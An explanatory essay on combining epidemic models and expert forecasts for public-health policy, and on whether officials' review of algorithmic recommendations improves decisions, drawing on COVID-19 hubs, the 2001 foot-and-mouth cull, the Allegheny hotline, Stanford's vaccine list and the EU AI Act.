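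A clearer case of shared bias came in 2024. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined nine models. All the scenarios assumed that the virus would escape people's immunity at a steady rate over the year, and the combined projection put the highest peak in December or January. But a variant that was unusually good at escaping immunity arrived in the summer and caused a large wave in August, and the winter wave was small. More teams with the same instructions would probably have made the same mistake.

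The projections of weekly deaths were much better, with close to 95% of the observed figures inside the 95% ranges. Loo and colleagues say the main purpose was to compare vaccination policies in any case. In the scenarios with faster immune escape, the ensemble projected that recommending the vaccine to everyone, not just people at high risk, would prevent another 2,000 deaths. Nobody can check that figure directly, because the country followed only one of the two policies. The hub still works the same way, and *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026) presents its nineteenth COVID-19 round, with eight teams.

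### Asking experts as well

People in the field may know things that no model includes, such as which roads have flooded or where fighting has stopped vaccination. Their errors could therefore differ from the models', which would make their judgements a useful addition to an ensemble.

Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, tested this during the 2018–2020 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. From November 2019 to March 2020 they interviewed 15 experts, mostly from the World Health Organization and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The experts estimated how likely each health zone was to reach 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases in the following month. Two models also estimated these probabilities, using recent cases and each zone's population and location.

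The experts' average forecast did about as well as the models, and no expert beat that average overall. The two groups made different mistakes. Experts overestimated the chance of small flare-ups and underestimated the chance of large ones. For January, they gave the zone of Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, but it had 22. In March there were no cases, as the experts had broadly expected, and the models did badly.

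Adding the models' forecasts to the experts' improved predictions of whether the main zones would reach two cases, but made predictions worse for the other zones that experts had named as a concern.

The study is too small to show that experts and models are equally good in general. The epidemic was fading, so few zones reached the higher thresholds. The models used data up to the start of each month, while some experts gave their answers two weeks earlier. Some experts may also have seen the models' forecasts on an online dashboard, in which case their errors were less independent than they seemed.

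### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Critics argue that in Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, several models supported a drastic policy for the same bad reasons. The traditional method was to kill the animals on infected farms and any others they might have infected. Modelling groups' projections of the epidemic suggested killing the animals on neighbouring farms too. The government adopted this "contiguous cull", aiming to kill animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48. *Parallels, differences and lessons* puts the number of animals killed under all the disease-control policies at 4.2 million.

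*Wrong, but Useful* quotes Professor David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, defending the models to a parliamentary inquiry. "Please do not say it is just a computer model," he told the members, because the models had been fitted to data from the early stages of the same outbreak. Their predictions had also matched the later course of the epidemic very closely. But a model can predict the number of cases correctly and still be wrong about which measure is reducing them.

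In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) argue that the traditional methods had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. They say the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock numbers and improbable assumptions. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* also describes the cull as "driven by unvalidated predictive models". If these critics are right, agreement between the modelling groups made ministers more confident without giving them much more evidence, because models that use the same wrong farm data tend to make the same mistakes.

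Modellers have defended the policy. In *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) simulated the epidemic again and found that a national policy of culling neighbouring farms reduced the number of farms that lost livestock. The University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease* says that the disease would have affected more than three times as many farms without the wider cull.

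Both replies rely on simulations, so they are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the models misrepresent how the disease spreads. But the critics' argument about timing is also incomplete, because a shrinking epidemic can still reach many farms before it ends, and the wider cull may have shortened it. The dispute might have been easier to settle if one group had used separate farm records and its own estimates of transmission. If its results had also supported the cull, the agreement would have been much better evidence for it.

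### Several algorithms on one model

Running several algorithms protects against a poor search, but it cannot correct a wrong epidemic model. In the Paris study, for example, all three algorithms used the model's doubtful assumption about how slowly transmission recovers after a lockdown. So once two good algorithms give similar results, a ministry will usually learn more from a second epidemic model than from a third algorithm.

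Officials also have to combine policies differently from predictions. They can average ten estimates of bed numbers, but if a March lockdown is best in one model and a May lockdown is best in another, an April lockdown may be wrong in both. It is safer to test every candidate policy on every model, then compare the policies by their average results or by their largest regret, which is the most that each falls short of the best policy in any one model.

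Averaging models also weakens the optimiser's curse. In the earlier example with ten equally good policies, the one the ministry chose looked 1,540 deaths better than it was. If the ministry averaged ten models whose errors had a correlation of 0.6, the exaggeration would fall to about 1,230 deaths. If the errors were unrelated, it would fall to about 490. Averaging would not remove a bias that favours the same policy in every model.

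### Policies and models written by AI

Another way to use diversity is to combine many teams' work into new policies. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, started with 169 programs from the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a competition to design COVID-19 restrictions. They trained a neural network to imitate each program, then used evolutionary search to combine and alter the networks. The new policies offered better trade-offs between cases and restrictions than the teams' own programs or policies evolved from scratch. However, one predictive model scored all the policies, so the method still depends on a single model of the epidemic.

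AI could also make new epidemic models much easier to build. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a program, tests it and keeps improving it. The system produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC's ensemble.

*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulators that can compare policies. An AI agent writes the simulator, checks its structure and corrects faults. In one test, the researchers changed only the vaccination strategy and the virus's ability to escape immunity, and the simulated infections, hospital admissions and deaths moved in sensible directions. This is a useful check, but a simulator can get the direction of an effect right and its size badly wrong. The 17 county models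 also disagreed about the size of the effect.

With such tools, a ministry might obtain 20 models as quickly as a research team now builds one. If the same language model wrote all 20, they would be much less useful than 20 separate opinions. Using different language models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

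Errors on test questions may not carry over to epidemic simulators. A ministry could find out by running the simulators on past outbreaks and measuring how strongly their errors correlate. If the correlation were 0.9, averaging 20 models would reduce the typical error by only about 5%.

### What extra models cost

The county exercise produced its first results after about a month and its final results about a month later. Groups spent a median of 64 working hours on it, and one spent 1,000. Infections that double every week grow sixteenfold in four weeks, so a government that waits for an ensemble could lose more from the delay than it gains in accuracy. Shea and colleagues suggest acting on the first round in an emergency and revising the decision after the second.

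Practice makes the process faster. The Scenario Modeling Hub took five weeks on average to go from scenarios to published projections, but it produced two emergency rounds on the Omicron variant just over two weeks apart. But Omicron's arrival had made one earlier round obsolete before the hub could release it.

Many countries would also struggle to find enough modelling teams. Australia's official COVID-19 ensemble contained about three models on average, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, fewer than the four to six that Becker and colleagues recommend. A poorer country might have one model or none, and would have to rely on foreign teams that know less about its hospitals and people.

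More models also give officials more chances to find one that supports what they already want to do. Suppose a policy is bad, and each of ten models has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one favours it is 65%. A minister could then cite that model and truthfully announce that scientific modelling supports the policy. Unrelated errors make the models' average more accurate, but they also make it more likely that at least one model will wrongly favour the policy.

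Governments can limit this by deciding which models to include and how to combine them before anyone sees the results, then publishing the results from every model. Dudley and Eisenberg also want forecasting hubs to publish the correlations between models' errors. Officials could then see whether eight models whose results support a measure provide eight independent pieces of evidence or closer to two.

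### How to test whether variety improves decisions

Better forecasts do not prove that an ensemble leads to better policies. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) illustrates this with vaccination. Two sets of projections can have the same error at the vaccination level a country reached but very different errors at levels it did not reach. A policy choice depends on the difference in outcomes between levels, and researchers can observe the outcome at only one of them.

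Simulated epidemics avoid this problem because researchers can run the same epidemic under every policy. One team would write several dozen detailed epidemics and release only the early case reports. Other teams would build models from those reports, and an optimiser would choose measures in three ways: with one carefully tested model, with six models that share data and methods, and with six models that deliberately differ in both. Each approach would have the same deadline and computing time.

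The researchers would then apply the chosen measures to the original epidemics and count the deaths and days of restrictions. If the six similar models did as well as the six different ones, organisers could focus on recruiting enough teams and worry less about variety. If the single model did as well as either group, a government could act weeks earlier. The epidemics would need to include surprises for every modelling team, such as a Delta-like variant, because the hub's models failed together when the virus or people's behaviour changed unexpectedly.

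## Whether review by officials improves the decision

Several models can share an error, so someone may still have to catch it before a recommendation takes effect. People who think optimisers should only advise rely on officials to do this and to account for what the objective leaves out. But review can also make decisions worse, because officials can reject good recommendations.

Suppose an algorithm's recommendations are wrong in a share e of cases. Reviewers reject a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the sound ones, and every rejection turns a wrong decision into a right one or a right decision into a wrong one. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

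e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the algorithm's error rate, h is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and f is the share of sound ones they reject. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as algorithms improve. If the algorithm is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, reviewers must reject wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which they reject sound ones. Reviewers who rejected six of the ten wrong recommendations and a tenth of the sound ones would leave 13 wrong decisions instead of 10. If the algorithm were wrong in 20 cases out of 100, reviewers with the same rejection rates would reduce the errors from 20 to 16.

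This count treats all errors as equally harmful. The reviewers in the first example would still be worth having if letting a wrong recommendation through did more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Preventing rare disasters can therefore justify review even if it leads to more errors overall, but defenders of review need evidence that reviewers catch disasters and not just small faults.

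### The case that human review fails

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks governments have adopted human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, as when a judge sees a defendant's risk score and decides whether to follow it.

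Some of these rules restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can satisfy them by appointing someone who approves everything. Other rules give staff real discretion, but Green finds that people tend to use it badly. American judges have often overridden advice to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London who checked the matches from a facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

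The strictest rules call for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers understand the algorithm and weigh its advice against everything else they know. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green considers it a deeper problem that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

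Green's second objection is that having a human reviewer shields a flawed system from criticism. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion that staff had to review. Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief's department had chosen to use a system that he said was wrong 96% of the time.

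Green does not want to remove the reviewers and leave the algorithm in charge. He wants agencies to prove, before they adopt an algorithm, that both it and its oversight work. An agency would first publish a written case that the algorithm suits the decision, which depends on how far the algorithm has earned trust in testing and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
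|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely automatic | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can check it. It would test this on lay volunteers, then on practitioners in a laboratory, and keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the city council approves it.

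Greece made border testing automatic but required political approval for travel rules, which fits this table fairly well. A lockdown needs so much discretion that Green's default would be to leave the optimiser out until research showed that it improved officials' decisions. A ministry could not do that research in the first weeks of a pandemic, so it would have to test and approve the system in advance, on simulated outbreaks that might not resemble the next one.

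Defenders of review can make two replies to Green, though neither is evidence that ministers are good reviewers. First, they can reply that most of Green's evidence concerns judges, police officers and caseworkers, who make many decisions about individuals under time pressure. A health minister makes a few large decisions and has advisers who can spend days on each one. Second, they can object that Green's standard is lopsided, since nobody has proved that ministers choose well without an algorithm.

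### People and AI together

The broadest evidence comes from outside public health. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

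To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by its standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. This second gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as officials do when they select control measures.

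Where people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

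These averages slightly understate how well the combination does against the better of the two alone. The researchers identified the better one after seeing the results, so luck can inflate its score, as in the optimiser's curse. An agency has to choose before it knows which is better. Results also varied widely between experiments. Each experiment scored people only on the researchers' own measure, so participants could earn no credit for noticing that the measure left out something important, which is a large part of what officials are supposed to do.

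AI has improved greatly since 2023. If the pattern still holds, a human reviewer is now more likely to make the result worse in tasks where AI has overtaken people. Nobody knows whether choosing epidemic measures is one of those tasks, because learned policies have beaten governments only in simulations.

Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. In two Dutch experiments, participants evaluated a schoolteacher after being given a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, which is evidence against automation bias. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with civil servants, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory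 algorithm in the benefits system had made them more careful. An official who reviews which districts should face stricter measures could show the same bias, and an average error rate would not reveal it.

### Staff who overrode faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides the best field evidence in favour of review. It examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced an algorithm that gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's official records. Calls with the highest predicted risk carried a "mandatory" label, and staff could decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval.

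The county later discovered that a technical fault had made the program miscalculate some scores. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the change.

After the algorithm was introduced, staff still investigated about 45% of calls, but they chose more of the high-scoring calls and fewer of the low-scoring ones. They did not follow the scores blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores and 15% of the others.

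Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating the call, in 34% of all cases where it appeared and 43% of cases where it was wrong. At those rates, about 40% of all labels would have had to be wrong for most of the overrides to have involved wrong labels. That is unlikely, because the displayed scores were usually equal or very close to the correct ones. Most overrides therefore probably involved correct labels. Those overrides were not necessarily mistakes, since staff had to consider more than the score, but the figures do not show that staff could reliably tell wrong labels from correct ones.

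The understated scores may also make the staff look more skilled than they were. Some of the corrected scores used details that changed after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. An investigation that uncovered such details could have raised the corrected score and made the decision to investigate look wiser than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the technical fault.

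The researchers attribute the staff's success mainly to independent information. Staff listened to the call themselves and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the program misread them. Many had also done the job before they had the program, and new recruits might rely on it more.

Health officials sometimes have this kind of second source. If a model lists hospital wards as empty, a minister's staff can phone the hospitals to check. They have no similar way to check the infectious period of a new virus, and the modellers probably used the same case reports that the officials have. The Allegheny result is therefore good evidence that officials can correct a model's errors about current conditions, but much weaker evidence that they can correct its predictions.

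### The Stanford vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, used a formula to decide which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents (doctors in specialist training) made the list, although many residents were treating COVID-19 patients. Some senior staff who worked from home were ahead of them.

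The formula was a simple points system with no machine learning. It gave points for age, for the risk attached to an employee's job and department, and for categories in the state's guidance. Residents received low scores because most were young and, since they rotate between departments, they had no fixed workplace to enter.

Many people had reviewed the formula, including ethicists and infectious-disease specialists who had worked on it for weeks. Each of its criteria was defensible, but the reviewers apparently either did not count how many people in each job would be on the list or did not act on the result. A table of doses by job would have revealed the problem, even to someone who did not know how the formula worked.

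According to a letter from the chief residents, the hospital's leaders learned of the error earlier that week, before the vaccinations began, and decided to release the list without revising it. They apologised and changed the plan only after residents protested. A director told the protesters that the algorithm had not worked. This is an example of the blame-shifting Green describes, except that the managers blamed the formula instead of junior staff.

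In this case, expert review of the formula failed, but the residents found the fault as soon as they could see the result. Health agencies could therefore show a draft list to the people it affects while there is still time to change it.

### Evidence from outbreaks

There is almost no direct evidence on how well officials review epidemic models. For *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) screened about 4,000 records and found 33 studies that assessed how useful models had been to decision-makers. None measured usefulness objectively. In 31, modellers reflected on their own work, and only two gave the views of decision-makers. The review left out studies of specific COVID-19 restrictions because other reviews covered them, so it may have missed some relevant cases.

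The modellers thought their work was most useful when they planned it with officials. They complained of poor data, uncoordinated decision-making, too little money and officials who misunderstood uncertainty. These problems are plausible, but modellers are unlikely to report their own overconfidence, and officials might have given a different account.

Oliver Morgan, an official at the World Health Organization, says in *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses* (2019) that there is little evidence that forecasts improve outbreak management. Early forecasts are often too uncertain to act on, and decision-makers may not know about them or understand them. One forecast of the West African Ebola epidemic was an exception, as it was a key factor in the American government's decision to send troops to Liberia.

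He also acknowledges that without good data, officials rely on disease experts, who differ in experience and often do not say which factors led to their advice. Decision-makers then have to trust the advice without knowing the reasons for it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on government decision-making found that ministers had acted too late in the spring of 2020. According to modelling cited in the report, a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The inquiry praised the scientific advisers' work but found that their advice was less effective than it could have been, partly because the government had not clearly stated its objectives. Ministers would have had to state an objective to use an optimisation model, although they might have stated it badly.

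Evidence to the inquiry also suggests that political leaders can find models hard to follow. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary in May 2020 that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about reopening schools. A prime minister can rely on advisers who understand the equations, but the quality of the review then depends on those advisers.

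Training for those advisers is patchy. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* reports on a survey, published in July 2026, of 105 people training to investigate outbreaks in Canada, Europe and the United States. Two-thirds used AI in their work, but only one in five had received any training in it. Of those who used it, 91% used it to fix errors in code and 75% to write code. A quarter had ethical concerns, including about relying on AI too much.

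The late-2024 survey did not ask about optimisers, so it cannot show how well these trainees would review one. It does suggest a risk that reviewers will increasingly use AI to check work that AI helped to write, when both may make the same mistakes. Course organisers have begun to respond. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)*, a training resource from August 2026, calls for continuous evaluation of what AI can do and how it fits into the programmes.

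### Policies that officials can read

Officials cannot check a policy that exists only as the settings of a neural network. In *Context matters*, Probert, Lakkur and colleagues (2019) tried two ways of making learned policies readable, using simulated outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease.

In the first study, researchers trained a neural network to choose which farms to cull. Even with 30 farms and one cull a day, a full table of its policy would have needed about 6 × 10¹⁵ entries, so they ran the policy 2,000 times and recorded which farms it culled. In a landscape with two clusters of farms, it always culled the two farms that linked them before either could become infectious and spread the disease to the second cluster. A veterinary official can understand and question a rule to cull the farms that link the clusters.

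The second method made the policy simple from the start. In an area with 4,001 farms, officials had to choose once between culling and vaccinating livestock within 3 km of each infected farm. The policy depended only on how many farms were infected and how large an area the outbreak covered, so the researchers could print it as a chart with those quantities on the axes, showing where culling or vaccination was better. They made separate charts for different limits on the number of carcasses awaiting disposal. Vaccination was nearly always better when the limit was 12,000 or less, and culling when it was 18,000 or more. Between those limits, the better choice depended on the outbreak.

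On average, this policy shortened outbreaks by 2.6 days compared with always using the same measure. When the researchers started simulated outbreaks in places the algorithm had not encountered in training, it did no better than the fixed measures. Officials cannot learn this from the map, so a readable policy also needs a clear statement of the conditions in which the modellers tested it.

Unclear wording can also lead an official to choose the wrong measure. At intermediate carcass limits, the paper recommends culling when few farms are infected relative to the area of the outbreak, and describes such outbreaks as densely clustered. Few infected farms in a large area would normally count as sparse, and the same sentence recommends vaccination for sparse outbreaks. An official who had the map could look up the answer instead of relying on the sentence.

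It is still unclear whether readable policies improve review. Probert and colleagues did not test theirs on officials, and the experiments described by Green and by Vaccaro and colleagues found little benefit from explanations. But those explanations usually accompanied a single recommendation, and the reviewer often had to decide quickly. A map of the whole policy lets officials look for strange recommendations months before an outbreak and ask the modellers to explain or correct them.

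### Time, authority and a record of reasons

Reviewers need enough time to question a recommendation before approving it. Morgan notes that sophisticated analysis often arrives too late to be useful, and that plain descriptions of who is ill, where and since when are sometimes enough at the start of an outbreak. If an optimiser takes until Thursday evening to produce a recommendation for Friday morning, nobody can seriously review it. A ministry could set a delivery deadline and fall back on a pre-agreed rule whenever the modellers miss the deadline.

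Officials can use the waiting time to write down what they would do without the model. Green cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The written decisions also give the ministry a record of how often officials change their minds after seeing the model's suggestion. The ministry is wasting its money on the model if they never do, and the review is probably a formality if they always abandon their own choice for the model's.

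Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a model's recommendation, and some protection when a reasonable refusal turns out badly. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override its strongest recommendations, yet staff overrode a third of them. A stricter rule might have prevented some bad overrides, but it would also have made faulty scores harder to correct. At Stanford, the people who spotted the error apparently could not stop the list, or chose not to.

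An official who overrides a recommendation should record the reason in enough detail for someone to check later. For example, "The bridge to the northern district is closed, so vaccine cannot arrive before the 14th" is a fact that the modellers can verify and add to the next run, whereas "local conditions" is too vague. Morgan wants analysts to work alongside response teams because local politics, poor security and damaged roads can make a theoretically good plan impossible. Recorded reasons would also show whether officials mostly supply such missing facts or simply prefer another policy.

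Officials should record their reasons for accepting recommendations, at least for a sample, as well as their reasons for overriding them. Otherwise the ministry would examine only the overrides and miss faulty advice that everyone approved.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

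Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so an agency could comply while delegating thousands of choices to an algorithm. It also does not require evidence that the overseers catch errors. Green made a similar criticism of the 2021 draft, which called oversight necessary but did not require anyone to test how well people worked with a system before it was used.

The Act covers only some public health algorithms. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and systems that assess the health risk posed by a person entering the EU. A border-testing program like Greece's would therefore probably count as high-risk. An optimiser that advised a government on when to impose a national lockdown would not obviously fit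 any category, because it makes no judgement about a particular person. A points formula like Stanford's might fall outside the Act because software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act.

The law is strictest about small decisions on individuals and may not cover the largest decisions on whole populations. This makes some sense, because parliaments and courts already supervise lockdowns, while a traveller flagged by an algorithm has few other protections. The duties for the listed systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

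### Comparing decisions with and without review

For small, frequent decisions, an agency could measure the effect of review directly. Suppose an algorithm produces a daily list of people to test or call. Reviewers would mark the changes they wanted on every list, but the agency would apply them to only half the lists, chosen at random. It could then compare how many infections the tests found, or how many people the calls helped, with and without the changes.

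If officials' changes made the results worse, the agency could stop reviewing individual cases and spend the staff time on monitoring the system. If the changes helped only when the reviewer knew about something specific, such as a flood or a faulty laboratory, the agency could allow overrides only in such cases. Greece may already have useful data, since its border agents tested a few travellers at their own discretion. Researchers could compare the infection rate among those travellers with the rate among similar travellers whom the algorithm chose.

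Researchers cannot randomise the review of national lockdowns in this way, but they could give teams of officials the same fictional epidemics and an optimiser's recommendation for each, then simulate both the original recommendation and the officials' final version. Some of the background documents would mention a harm missing from the optimiser's objective, such as the closure of the only dialysis clinic in a region.

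The choice of score would decide the result. If the researchers used the optimiser's own objective, officials who accepted a slightly lower score to keep the clinic open would appear to have made a mistake. A panel of citizens should therefore compare the full outcomes without knowing which policy came from the optimiser. If the panel usually preferred the officials' policies, review would be adding something the objective had missed. If it usually preferred the optimiser's, supporters of the advice-only view would have to argue that accountability justifies the worse results.
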